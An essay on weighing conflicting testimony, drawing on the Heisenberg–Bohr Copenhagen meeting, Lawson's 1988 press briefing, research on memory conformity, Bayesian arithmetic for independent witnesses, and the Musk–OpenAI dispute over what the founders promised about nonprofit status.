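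Heisenberg's letter to his wife was written much closer to the visit than any other account, and it settles the dates. Heisenberg told Jungk that the visit took place at about the end of October, which is more than a month too late. The 1954 note first gave the year as 1940, and someone later corrected it with the remark "seemingly 41!". Aaserud found that Bohr misdated the meeting repeatedly. Dean also put a real conversation on the wrong day, so these errors do not show that either man was wrong about the substance. They do make it hard to accept Bohr's claim that he remembered "every word". Heisenberg hedged with "probably" and "as far as I can remember", and warned Jungk that his wording "can certainly not be accurate anymore". That warning was surely right, since people in laboratory studies forget most of a conversation within a month. But his caution about the wording does not show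 that he was right about the purpose of what he said.

Only Heisenberg and Bohr knew at first hand what they said to each other. When Aage Bohr denied that anyone had mentioned a plan to prevent atomic weapons, he could only have been relying on what his father had or had not told him. Gottstein (2001), who asked both Heisenberg and Weizsäcker about the visit, reports in *Heisenberg's Message to Bohr* that Heisenberg came back from the talk in despair and spoke to Weizsäcker immediately. Weizsäcker was therefore a slightly better witness than Aage Bohr, because he saw Heisenberg's mood himself, although he knew what was said only from Heisenberg.

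Each man also had a reason to prefer his own version. Jungk had written that he hoped his book would clear up "the myth of the 'Nazi' Heisenberg", so Heisenberg knew the author was sympathetic, and he asked to see the passage before publication. The historian Mark Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that German scientists had to justify their war work after the Holocaust and Hiroshima, and that this need produced a legend of physicists who had tried to prevent all nuclear weapons. Bohr had later worked with the Allied bomb project, and he would look bad in a story where Heisenberg came to prevent the bomb and Bohr turned him away.

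Authors decide what to include partly by who they expect will read it. Heisenberg had the censor in mind when he wrote to Elisabeth, and he carried the letter back to Germany to post it. He promised to tell her "everything that happened to me" when he got home. He would have left military secrets out of the letter whether or not he had discussed them with Bohr, so the fact that it doesn't mention bombs is almost no evidence of what they discussed. Bohr intended to send his draft, though he never did, and he planned to relate its contents to the head of the Danish Foreign Office and to an ambassador, so it was not a private confession.

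Both men wrote things that weakened their own case. Heisenberg conceded that his caution had been a mistake, and that a proposal for both sides to hold back was indirectly, "if one wants to exaggerate the point", in Hitler's favour, since the Americans were much more likely to get the bomb. Bohr, though angry, wrote that he had always had the impression that the Germans had arranged their visit to check that the Danes were unharmed and to try to help them. He may have been being polite to an old friend, but because the remark did not help him in the quarrel, it is still good evidence that he did not see the visit simply as hostile.

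Documents written for other purposes are the most useful check, because their authors were not arguing about Copenhagen. Powers notes that Weizsäcker remembered Heisenberg and Bohr talking on a walk along the Langelinie, the harbour promenade. In his letter to Elisabeth, Heisenberg described spending Thursday morning there with Weizsäcker. Weizsäcker may have moved his own walk into the story, as Dean moved lines from one meeting to another. Bohr insisted that news of a possible bomb could not have shocked him, but in 1943 he wrote to the British physicist James Chadwick that any immediate use of the new atomic discoveries was "impracticable". He had long known that a bomb was possible in theory but did not expect anyone to build one soon, so Heisenberg's confidence could well have startled him. Rozental recalled that Bohr went back to the blackboard and reworked his calculations.

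| Account | Time after the visit | Knowledge | Author's interest | Expected readers | Costly statements | Check against other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg to his wife | None | Direct | Reassuring her, avoiding trouble | His wife, perhaps a censor | Few | The best evidence for dates and places |
| Note of 1954 | 12 years | Bohr's memory in a son's handwriting | Recording his help to the Allies | Unclear | Admits that the message failed in London | Wrong year at first |
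| Heisenberg to Jungk | 15 years | Direct | Defending his war record | Jungk and the public | His caution was a mistake; his proposal favoured Hitler | Wrong month |
| Bohr's first draft | 16 years | Direct | Rebutting Heisenberg | Heisenberg and two officials | Credits the visitors with wanting to help | Partly at odds with his 1943 letter |
| Aage Bohr | 26 years (first published after 23) | From his father | Defending his father | The public | None | Agrees with the 1954 note |
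| Elisabeth Heisenberg | Nearly 40 years | From her husband | Defending her husband | The public | Calls his hope "vague" | Goes further than his own letters |

### What happens when accounts pass from person to person

Jan Vansina, a historian of Central Africa, often studied societies that had kept no written archives. His *Oral Tradition as History* (1985) treats a testimony as the end of a chain of people, each of whom hears an account and passes it on until somebody writes it down. The historian has to work out who these people were and what each might have added or dropped.

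Bohr's version went through such a chain of retellings before anyone could read his drafts. The physicist Harry Lipkin reported in a 2001 letter to Physics Today that Bohr had told another physicist, Amos de Shalit, what Heisenberg's message was: Germany would win the war and build a new high-tech Europe, so "Why don't you join us?" Lipkin concluded that they had probably not even discussed an atomic bomb. The Bohr papers, released the next year, showed that he was wrong. But in his draft Bohr does complain that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker expected a German victory and thought the Danes foolish to hold back from German offers of cooperation. The retelling preserved the invitation but left out the discussion of weapons, which mattered most to the physicists arguing about the meeting.

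Another chain of testimony concerns a drawing. Bohr arrived in the United States in December 1943 with a sketch that he feared showed a German bomb. On 31 December physicists met at Los Alamos, the laboratory that was building the American bomb, and recognised it as a reactor. Hans Bethe, who was there, said that Bohr had told him Heisenberg drew it. Aage Bohr, who had travelled with his father, wrote to Powers that Heisenberg "certainly drew no sketch". In a 2001 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein argued that the information came from Hans Jensen, another German physicist, who visited Bohr in 1942 and 1943. Powers replied that this was all conjecture, and he was right about Jensen. But Bernstein also cited Bohr's wartime letters to Chadwick, which show that Bohr thought nuclear energy impracticable early in 1943 but by late summer was describing uranium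 in a tank of heavy water, roughly Heisenberg's reactor design. If Heisenberg had drawn it for him in 1941, it would be odd for Bohr to change his mind only in 1943.

The claim that Heisenberg proposed a pact grew as other people retold it. In his letter to Jungk, Heisenberg asked whether physicists might agree among themselves not to attempt a bomb. Frayn found that he claimed even less in a 1965 interview, saying only that Bohr had perhaps sensed such a wish. But according to Aage Bohr, Jungk wrote in his book that German physicists had submitted "a secret plan" to his father. Heisenberg's wife, Elisabeth, also claimed more than he did, since he told Jungk only that he had called a bomb possible in principle. Because other people made these larger claims, rejecting them does not refute Heisenberg's own account. The same caution applies when a funder hears about a lab leader's pledge from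 a friend who heard about it from a guest at the dinner.

### Errors with a pattern

The Italian oral historian Alessandro Portelli thought some wrong dates were worth studying, though historians usually discard them once corrected. Luigi Trastulli, a young steelworker from Terni, died in March 1949 when police attacked a protest against Italy's joining NATO. Many of the people Portelli interviewed decades later placed the death in 1953, during street fighting over mass dismissals at the steelworks. *The Death of Luigi Trastulli* (1991) argues that the wrong date reflects how the killing weighed on the workers, who had been unable to respond to it in 1949. Placing it in 1953 made his death part of the town's great fight for jobs, a struggle they had actually waged.

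These accounts are wrong about when Trastulli died, but so many people made the same mistake that it is good evidence of what his death meant in Terni. The mistakes about the date of the Copenhagen visit have no such pattern. Heisenberg dated the visit a month too late and Bohr's note dated it a year too early, and since neither change makes a better story for anyone, they look like ordinary forgetting. The movement towards a pact is more like the mistake in Terni, because it runs one way, towards a story in which German physicists had tried to keep the bomb from everyone. It shows what Heisenberg's defenders needed the visit to have been, but not what he said.

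The Oral History Association, the US professional body for oral historians, advises interviewers to research the subject beforehand, make a good recording and preserve it with information about how the interview came about. It asks people who use interviews to recognise that interviews are subjective and to interpret them in context. The American Institute of Physics prints a similar warning on Bromberg's *Interview of Werner Heisenberg* (1970), noting that later experiences, contact with other people and feelings about an event can change a memory. These practices let a later reader see what the interviewer asked and when the witness began to say something new, though they cannot correct a false memory.

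### What the talk did to Bohr

The two men's accounts agree about more than Bohr's anger suggests. In both, Heisenberg raised the military use of fission and described a bomb as possible, and Bohr concluded that Germany was working seriously on one. The 1954 note gives much the same account and predates Jungk's book, so Bohr was not just reacting to what Heisenberg had published there. Both men agreed that Bohr was disturbed. He rejected Heisenberg's use of the word "shock", preferring "silence and gravity", but in a later draft that Frayn quotes he called his reaction "alarm". He said the news of a German race for the weapon had disturbed him.

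This is about as secure as a fact about an unrecorded conversation can be, because it comes from two witnesses with opposite interests and from people who saw them afterwards. How quickly the friendship broke is less certain. Heisenberg wrote that the Saturday evening was in many ways "especially nice", so Bohr may have hidden his feelings, or they may have hardened later.

In both accounts, Heisenberg also spoke vaguely. He said he had used allusions for fear of his life, and Bohr wrote of vague terms. Neither man gained from admitting this, since it left Heisenberg's message unclear and made Bohr's "firm impression" an inference. Professor Hans-Peter Dürr, who worked with Heisenberg after the war and whom Frayn also cites, thought Heisenberg had expected a hint to be enough because the two could once finish each other's sentences. Even a perfect transcript of the Copenhagen talk might not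 settle what Heisenberg meant. A lab leader who hints at a plan because rivals or lawyers might hear of it also risks being misunderstood.

### What Heisenberg wanted

Powers thinks Heisenberg did not want to build a bomb for Hitler and came to ask what physicists should do. In a 2000 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he cited three reports that German physicists were holding back. All three date from before or during the war, so they cannot be post-war excuses. One dates from the summer of 1939, before Heisenberg had joined any army project. Another, a May 1943 report that his institute was raising difficulties on purpose, came through a spy. The best is a message that the physicist Fritz Reiche carried to America in April 1941 from a friend of Heisenberg's, saying that Heisenberg "tries to delay the work as much as possible". It is second-hand testimony about an intention, but it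 predates the visit by five months, and Powers's critics should address it. Powers also points to June 1942, when Heisenberg persuaded Albert Speer, the minister in charge of the war economy, that a bomb was too big and uncertain a project for wartime.

Paul Lawrence Rose, a historian and Heisenberg's harshest critic, answered in the same exchange that the visit was an "intelligence foray" to find out how far the Allies had got. In his view, Heisenberg held back from a bomb only because he had miscalculated that it would take tons of uranium-235. British intelligence secretly recorded the captured German physicists in August 1945, and on those recordings Heisenberg explains such a calculation, but his colleague Otto Hahn also asks him why he used to say that 50 kilograms would be enough. The recordings therefore support Rose's account of the miscalculation but leave some doubt about what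 Heisenberg believed earlier. There is less evidence for Rose's claim that the visit was a spying mission. Powers pointed out that most German files survived and that nobody had found orders for such a mission or a report on it. Frayn thought Heisenberg must have wanted some hint of Allied work in any case, which would not rule out other motives.

Heisenberg's biographer, David Cassidy, started from Heisenberg's other wartime trips. In Physics Today (2000) he listed at least ten, to occupied countries and Switzerland. A Dutch colleague later said that on one of them, in 1943, Heisenberg called a Europe under German leadership "the lesser evil" compared with a Russian one. Cassidy found no wartime sign that the morality of fission research particularly troubled Heisenberg. He concluded that Heisenberg wanted to persuade Bohr that a German victory would not be so bad, and to get him to use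 his influence to stop Allied physicists from building a bomb. The Dutch remark is itself a remembered conversation, from two years after Copenhagen. Heisenberg's own letter about defending "our system" is better evidence for the first aim Cassidy described.

On 1 October 1941, ten days after leaving Copenhagen, Heisenberg wrote to a historian that people might one day find they had "the power to destroy the earth completely". He was evidently thinking about such weapons, though the letter doesn't show whether he feared them, wanted them or both. Walker (2024), in *Copenhagen*, concludes that fear of American atomic bombs falling on Germany best explains the visit. Walker adds that in 1942 Heisenberg sought support from Nazi officials by describing the power of atomic bombs and warning that the Americans might get them first, which fits badly with a wish to forestall all such weapons. Elisabeth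 Heisenberg also wrote that the thought of a bomb on Germany tortured her husband. Writers who otherwise disagree therefore support this motive, but Cassidy drew on her memoir for it, so Cassidy's account and hers do not count as separate evidence.

Bohr's alarm is about equally likely under each of these readings, so it cannot decide between them. As long as Heisenberg mentioned German work on a bomb, Bohr would have been alarmed whether Heisenberg was a friend hinting that he wanted moral advice, a visitor trying to learn Allied secrets, or a patriot who wanted American physicists to stop. A report from Heisenberg to a German agency would favour Rose, and a note by Weizsäcker from that night about a proposed agreement would favour Powers, but nobody has produced either.

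## Nigel Lawson's 1988 briefing: when many witnesses agree and the speaker denies it

On Friday 4 November 1988, Nigel Lawson, Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), talked off the record to ten political correspondents from the Sunday newspapers, whereas Heisenberg had one listener in Copenhagen. They met at 11 Downing Street, Lawson's official residence. The correspondents belonged to the Lobby, the group of journalists with special access to Parliament and to ministers' private briefings. Two days later their papers carried much the same story, that Lawson was considering means tests for benefits that went to all pensioners, so that only the poorer ones would keep them.

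Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's staff gave her a daily press digest. The digest for Monday 7 November records the Star attacking a "Scrooge plan" to scrap the pensioners' Christmas bonus, and ministers furious with Lawson (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1988). That afternoon Neil Kinnock, the leader of the opposition, made Lawson answer questions in the House of Commons.

Lawson denied the story. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, he told MPs that he had been discussing only a scheme to give poorer pensioners extra money on top of their existing benefits. He said he had hinted at this on Friday, and that the journalists had "misunderstood" and gone in for "a farrago of invention". When an MP called out that they would have shorthand notes, Lawson replied that they knew they "went behind afterwards", thought they did not have a good enough story, "and so they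 produced that".

A reader could use the journalists' notebooks to test whether they had misunderstood Lawson or made the story up. If they had misunderstood him, their notes would contain words with two possible meanings, whereas an invented story would have no basis in the notes. Lawson told them to look in their notebooks, which would be odd if his denial were false, though he may have been bluffing.

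David Winnick, a Labour MP, asked whether every journalist at the briefing had misunderstood, and whether the public should believe Lawson over all the newspapers. The next day, Hansard records, he quoted Robert Harris, the political editor of The Observer: "Ten people got exactly the same impression from the briefing." Winnick and Harris took the agreement among the reports as proof that they were true. Lawson accepted that the reports matched but attributed this to collusion.

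### The tape and the other evidence

Lawson's officials had tried to record the briefing. When the Lobby asked for a transcript, the Treasury said the recorder had developed a fault, according to The Times, as summarised in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's digest for 8 November. According to the 10 November digest, the Treasury was by then calling the tape "lost". Four days later, Lawson told MPs in a written answer in Hansard that the tape had "failed to record the discussion" and that his department had since re-used it.

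These explanations could all be true, since an official might well put a blank tape back in a drawer and record over it. But MPs had been asking for the recording since the Tuesday. In the same answer, Lawson disclosed that the Treasury had about 1,000 recorders and dictating machines and that roughly a quarter had developed a fault at some point in the previous year. A machine that breaks once a year still works on most days, so this figure doesn't show that a failure was likely on any given day. The Express thought the story the most "half-baked" since Nixon's secretary erased part of the Watergate tapes. The Guardian's editorial, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's digest for 14 November, was fairer, judging that new material published that weekend came "nowhere near proof of mendacity" but made Lawson's account look even less persuasive.

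Some of that material concerned other things Lawson had said, which Gordon Brown, a Labour Treasury spokesman and later prime minister, listed in a speech printed in Hansard. Lawson had apparently suggested that the journalists look at a list of "unpledged benefits", which the government had not promised to protect. He had also accepted that his plans would require the education of his own backbenchers. It is hard to see why either point would come up if he only wanted to give poor pensioners more money. Brown added that a second Treasury briefing, on the Saturday, offered "independent corroboration". That briefing is some evidence, because an official could have used it to correct a misunderstanding, but much of what the public knew about it presumably came from journalists too.

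The Times reported that social security officials were stunned to learn of the scheme for poorer pensioners, because their minister had withdrawn the idea during that year's spending negotiations. So the idea existed before the briefing, as Lawson claimed, but he may have become committed to it only after the row. Brown also asked him to list the statements the journalists had misreported. According to Hansard for 11 November, Lawson replied that he had nothing to add. He could have answered without a tape, since the Treasury had felt able to call The Independent's analysis of the briefing "broadly accurate".

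Macintyre (1993), in *Political Commentary*, looked back on the affair and found "some wrong on both sides". In his account, Lawson argued for "targeting" future increases in some benefits on the small minority of pensioners in real poverty, and did not speak of "means testing", although some papers had reported that he did. Brown described Lawson's view as favouring "targeting, and therefore means testing". That inference is reasonable, since targeting usually requires some test of who is poor. But a minister can target new money without taking existing benefits from anyone, and the frightening part of the Sunday stories was that pensioners might lose benefits they already had.

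### Whether there is one true version to recover

Edwards and Potter, psychologists who studied how people use language in arguments, used the affair in *The Chancellor's memory* (1992) to attack Neisser's study of John Dean. They analysed newspaper reports of the briefing, which the journalists had written from memory. They argued that each side built its version of events as part of its case, and explained away whatever did not fit to keep that case coherent. They called this "error accounting" and thought Neisser had done something similar for Dean, by sorting Dean's mistakes so that he came out truthful overall.

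Edwards and Potter objected that Neisser's three kinds of memory (for exact words, for gist and "repisodic") all assume a true original event against which a psychologist can measure the memory. Dean sometimes seemed to quote exactly and sometimes protested that his mind was not a tape recorder, a variation they attributed to what the questioning demanded of him. In their view, he was trying to assign guilt and avoid becoming the scapegoat, and nobody should treat any one of his accounts as his real memory. Brown and Reavey (2015), in *Dilemmas of Memory*, found this reading of Dean compelling.

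*A Model of Discourse in Action*, by Potter, Edwards and Wetherell, gives an example that helps explain the objection. At a rape trial, the defence lawyer suggested to the witness that a club was "where girls and fellas meet", and she answered "People go there." Both descriptions are true, but a jury would draw different conclusions from them. A researcher who treated either one as the record of what happened would be taking a side. "Targeting" and "means testing" are a similar pair.

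Memory researchers were unimpressed by the approach. Alan Baddeley, one of the best known in Britain, called it "hardly a model of memory", and Brown and Reavey, though sympathetic to Edwards and Potter, accepted this criticism. The approach also has trouble with plain facts. A working tape would have shown whether Lawson mentioned a list of unpledged benefits, even though it would not have settled whether "targeting" implied cuts. Dean put the million-dollar conversation on the wrong day, whatever his purpose in describing it. Edwards and Potter are most useful as a warning about people who explain why others agree. Lawson needed the journalists to have conferred and Winnick needed them not to have, so neither man's opinion on whether they did is good evidence.

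### What each further witness adds

The calculation for a single witness extends easily to several. If the accounts are independent given the truth, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios:

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

"Independent given the truth" means that once a reader knows whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help predict whether another witness will report it too. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a reader thinks it 20% likely that a minister proposed cuts, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each listener would report the proposal with probability 0.6 if the minister made it and 0.15 if not. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 4.

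| Accounts | Posterior odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One | ¼ × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Two, independent | ¼ × 4 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| Three, independent | ¼ × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
| Two, the second repeating the first | ¼ × 4 × 1 = 1 | 50% |
| Two, with an even chance that the second copied | ¼ × 4 × 1.39 = 1.39 | 58% |

A witness who repeats another would do so whether or not the claim was true, so the second account has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. The last row assumes an even chance that the second witness is copying. If the claim is true, the second witness agrees with probability 1 when copying and 0.6 otherwise, which averages to 0.8. If the claim is false, the probabilities are 1 and 0.15, which average to 0.575. The ratio is therefore 0.8/0.575, or 1.39. Even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of what a second witness adds, since the probability rises by eight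 points instead of thirty.

Ten independent witnesses would take the odds to 262,144 to 1. Nobody should be that sure of what a politician proposed at a briefing, which suggests that the witnesses were not fully independent. Winnick was in effect multiplying the odds by 4 ten times, but if Lawson's accusation is true, they should be multiplied by 4 at most once.

### Witnesses who talk to each other

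Lawson's accusation implied dishonesty, but people who compare recollections can come to agree without lying. Psychologists call this memory conformity. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with details the other lacked. All pairs except a control group then discussed the crime as if they had seen the same video. Afterwards each person took a recall test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

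The details that passed between partners were real, since the other video showed them, but the people who adopted them were wrong about having seen them. A police officer interviewing both members of a pair would have counted two witnesses to something that only one had seen, which is the fourth row of the table. The 71% is the share of people who took over at least one detail after discussing a film they had just watched. It would be a mistake to put it into the formula, because it is not the chance that a particular claim will spread.

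Conformity also spreads errors. According to Wright and colleagues, in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* (2009), people weigh their own memory against someone else's by how confident each of them is, how expert the other person seems, and the consequences of disagreeing. All three would have affected the Sunday correspondents if they compared notes after leaving Lawson. The Times reported that they had not expected much of a story and that some had not bothered to take full notes, so those with thin notes had reason to defer to a colleague with better ones. A correspondent who disagreed and left out news that nine rivals had on their front pages would also have had to explain the omission to an editor.

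Before Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, he rented a truck from a body shop in Kansas. One of the workers there remembered a second man with him. The other workers at first described no such person but later came to remember one too. The FBI searched at length for this accomplice, and the first worker eventually accepted that he had probably been thinking of another customer. His error had spread to the other workers' testimony, though all of them were presumably sincere.

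When several people agree about what a lab's leader told them, it therefore matters when each of them first gave their account and whom they had talked to by then. A message that one of them sent a friend on the night of the meeting is just as good evidence even if they have all discussed the meeting many times since. Interviews they give after years in the same social circle may together be worth little more than one account.

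### Does agreement itself make a story credible?

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several fairly unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, their agreement can make it highly probable, even though no single witness would deserve belief alone. The table shows the same effect, since two accounts that would each leave the claim at 50% alone raise it to 80% when combined.

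Erik Olsson argued in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement among witnesses doesn't make their claim more probable unless each witness is somewhat credible on their own and the accounts are independent. If a listener is just as likely to report a promise whether or not the leader made one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and ten such reports don't change the odds that the leader made it.

Coherence, the degree to which a set of accounts fits together, is also a poor guide because a more coherent set is not always more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson in his book, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even with everything else equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed that the answer can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. Of two stories that are equally probable beforehand, one may be more believable if the witnesses are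 poor and the other if they are good, although how well each story fits together has not changed. A journalist whose five sources "all line up" still has to find out how reliable each one is.

Agreement on something specific and unlikely tells a reader more than agreement on something vague. Two people who each pick a culprit at random from six suspects will agree one time in six, but with a hundred suspects they will agree only one time in a hundred. Similarly, two correspondents who both remember a list of unpledged benefits are better evidence than two who remember that Lawson talked about pensions. But their accounts would also match if one had copied the other, and copying produces a match more reliably than honest memory, which seldom keeps exact words. Accounts are most convincing when they agree on an unusual point but describe it in different words.

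### Shared mistakes and missing witnesses

Even listeners who never speak to each other can make the same mistake if the speaker's wording invites it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a minister who did not propose cuts would phrase things so that every listener thought the minister had. Even if all of them would certainly report a real proposal, their unanimous report is at most 20 times as likely if the minister proposed cuts as if the minister did not. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the minister proposed cuts can raise that to at most 83%, whether there are ten listeners or a thousand.

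Macintyre's account suggests that something like this happened to some of the correspondents, who heard "targeting" and wrote "means testing". Harris's words fit this too, since he said that ten people had got the same *impression*. Their agreement is strong evidence of what Lawson's remarks conveyed to an experienced political journalist that afternoon, but weaker evidence of what he had decided to do. A minister who briefs the press is still responsible for the impression he gives.

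People who heard nothing notable seldom come forward or get interviewed. Suppose a lab's leader has separate conversations with ten people and never makes a certain promise. If each listener has a 15% chance of wrongly reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. With twenty listeners it is 96%. So when a leader talks to many worried people, at least one is likely to report a promise, even if the leader never made one.

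Silence is also evidence. On the figures in the table, a listener is about 0.47 times as likely to report nothing if the claim is true as if it is false (0.4 / 0.85). Three independent accounts raise a 20% belief to 94%, but if four other people were at the same dinner and, when asked, remember no promise, the belief falls to 44%. The 0.6 probably overstates how well people remember, and with a lower figure each silent listener would count for less, as would a listener nobody had asked. Still, a reader who does not know how many people were in the room cannot tell whether the belief should be 94% or 44%.

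This problem affects the Sunday correspondents less than most groups of witnesses. An MP told the House that there were ten, and that "without exception" they reported the same thing, so the public was not hearing only from those with a story to tell. The witnesses who stayed silent worked for Lawson. Hansard shows that Winnick asked which officials had attended, and Lawson replied that it was not the practice to publish such details. Macintyre names one, John Gieve, the new press officer who had operated the tape recorder. An official who contradicted the Chancellor in public would have risked his career, so their silence is very little evidence that Lawson was right.

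## What OpenAI's founders told Elon Musk

Musk's lawyers had better evidence than Lawson's critics, who never obtained a recording. Musk's lawsuit forced the disclosure of years of emails between OpenAI's founders, along with the private journal of Greg Brockman, who often wrote down what people said and then argued with himself about it.

Musk complained that Altman and Brockman had assured him, while he was funding OpenAI, that it would stay a nonprofit. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), they answered that nobody had promised to keep it one forever. Both can be true, because someone can sincerely tell a donor "we're staying a nonprofit" without promising anything about the next ten years.

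Musk had no contract to settle the matter. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without one. His lawyer replied that the relationship between Musk and Altman was at that time "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). Musk testified to roughly $38 million in donations and office rent, though his lawyer had earlier said about $45 million.

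### The founding, 2015 and 2016

Altman and Musk discussed the lab's legal form before founding it. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to suggest an AI project whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, while its staff earned what they might at a successful startup. That November Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. The founders chose a nonprofit anyway, and in December they announced that it would work without any need to produce a financial return.

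The announcement is good evidence of what the founders planned in 2015, but weaker evidence of a promise to Musk in particular, since he was a founder and helped to make the announcement. The early emails also don't show that he saw the nonprofit form as the point of the venture, since he had argued for a different structure a month before the announcement.

Musk also gave an assurance in those weeks. He wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, and he emailed the others that he would cover whatever other donors did not provide. He gave about 4% of the $1 billion. Altman told the jury that Musk had "not come through on his promises", so each man accused the other of breaking promises. Musk's assurance was the more specific of the two and was in writing, but it was still of little use to OpenAI once the founders fell out.

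Gonzalez Rogers first weighed the emails in March 2025, when Musk asked her to stop OpenAI's conversion before trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found them "highly suggestive" but thought it a "toss-up" whether the founders had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the gifts for a charitable purpose. She also pointed to evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

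### The talks of 2017

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people in all areas, and they began to discuss a for-profit company. They used the names for company types loosely. A "C-corp" is an ordinary American company, and by "B-corp" they meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose.

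Brockman took notes of a call with Musk and Ilya Sutskever that September. OpenAI published them in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's lawyers, who had quoted a few words from them. On the call, Musk said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something still essentially philanthropic but structured as a B-corp, a C-corp "or something", without losing the moral high ground. Sutskever described a nonprofit that owned an ordinary company, but preferred a new company bound to the mission. Musk agreed. He added that he "would not shut down the non-profit", which "should still exist in some form", and said he would look into the details the next day.

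OpenAI chose this extract, and another page of the journal might give a different impression. But it was written at the time, and it is awkward for Musk. If he believed in September 2017 that his co-founders had promised to keep OpenAI purely a nonprofit, he probably wouldn't have offered to arrange the opposite without mentioning the promise. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that there was an 80% chance of a call like this if nobody had made such a promise and a 25% chance if somebody had. A reader who was 50% sure of the promise before seeing the notes should then be about 24% sure.

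The notes are weaker evidence against a narrower claim, that Musk agreed to a for-profit arm but expected a charity to stay in charge of it. By the time of the trial, this was closer to his legal case, which was about OpenAI's nonprofit board losing its sole control over the business. His lawyers' short quotation, "essentially philanthropic endeavor", supports this claim fairly well, but it does not support the claim that he donated on the understanding that OpenAI would never have a commercial side.

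The plan collapsed over who would run the new company. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. His co-founders did not take his word for it and wanted a written commitment, a protection Musk had gone without when he gave his money.

Around 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk that his terms could leave him in absolute control of AGI. He answered angrily that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. His lawsuit later relied on assurances he received in reply to this ultimatum. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes an email to Musk from Shivon Zilis, who acted as his liaison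 to OpenAI, saying that Brockman "would like to continue with the non-profit structure".

"Enthusiastic" and "would like to" express a feeling and a preference, not an explicit promise. But Musk had just said that he would pay only if he got a commitment, and people who answer an ultimatum warmly know how the other side will probably take it. Gonzalez Rogers read the exchange much as Musk did. In a ruling reproduced in part by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), she wrote that Altman had "again committed to that structure" in conversation with Zilis, and that Brockman had too.

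Zilis's emails are better evidence than anything the participants could remember in 2026, because she wrote them within days of the conversations and long before anyone sued. But Musk was reading Brockman's views in her words, and a go-between who wants two angry parties to reconcile has a reason to make each sound more agreeable than they were. She was also close to Musk, with whom she later had children, although she sat on OpenAI's board for a time after he left it.

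Zilis also carried messages from Musk to the founders. According to OpenAI, she told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that by "commit" Musk meant giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some period, and agreeing not to poach staff. They never accepted. OpenAI also wrote that she relayed Musk's remark that a B-corp might still be possible, though not for another six to nine months. That is OpenAI's account of Zilis's report of Musk's words, written eight years later during a lawsuit, so it deserves little weight unless an email supports it. The demand for specific terms is easier to believe because it fits the ultimatum Musk had put in writing.

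OpenAI wrote that in November there was a chance Musk would "resume funding" if the others accepted his conditions, so he had evidently stopped giving by then, apart from the rent, which he paid until 2020. What Altman and Brockman said in late September can't have persuaded him to make donations he had already made. If a promise led him to give most of the $38 million, somebody must have made it earlier, when Musk was himself suggesting other structures. Gonzalez Rogers thought the timing affected how much Musk could recover, or whether he had sued too late, but not whether he had a claim.

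### What Brockman wrote to himself

The jury saw entries from Brockman's journal from August, September and November 2017. The best known is from 6 November, when Brockman and Sutskever were preparing to meet Musk. Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", that he did not want to say so, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He then drafted a safer line saying they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

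The passage is evidence that Brockman had not already given Musk a firm commitment, though Musk's lawyers treated it as a confession. If he had, he probably would not have written that he must avoid giving one. If the chance of his writing it was 10% after a commitment and 40% without one, the entry would lower a 50% probability of an earlier commitment to 20%. Brockman also clearly understood the difference between a commitment and a warm remark, and knew that Musk was asking for a commitment.

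Other lines in the entry help Musk's case more. Brockman could not see OpenAI turning into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and predicted that Musk would correctly complain that the others "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. That complaint concerns what Brockman and Sutskever already wanted and were not telling Musk. OpenAI has commented that their preference for a B-corp "was not a secret". Musk probably did know that they had liked the idea in September, when he liked it too. He is less likely to have known that they still wanted it without him, because Brockman would then have had no reason to expect a justified complaint about honesty.

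After the meeting Brockman wrote that it had gone as well as it could have, and that Musk supported their attempt to raise money. He added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal" the nonprofit by converting it without Musk. So he felt he owed Musk something, but people can owe a major donor candour, or a say in what happens, without having promised a particular legal structure. The published extract doesn't show whether he used his safer line in the meeting.

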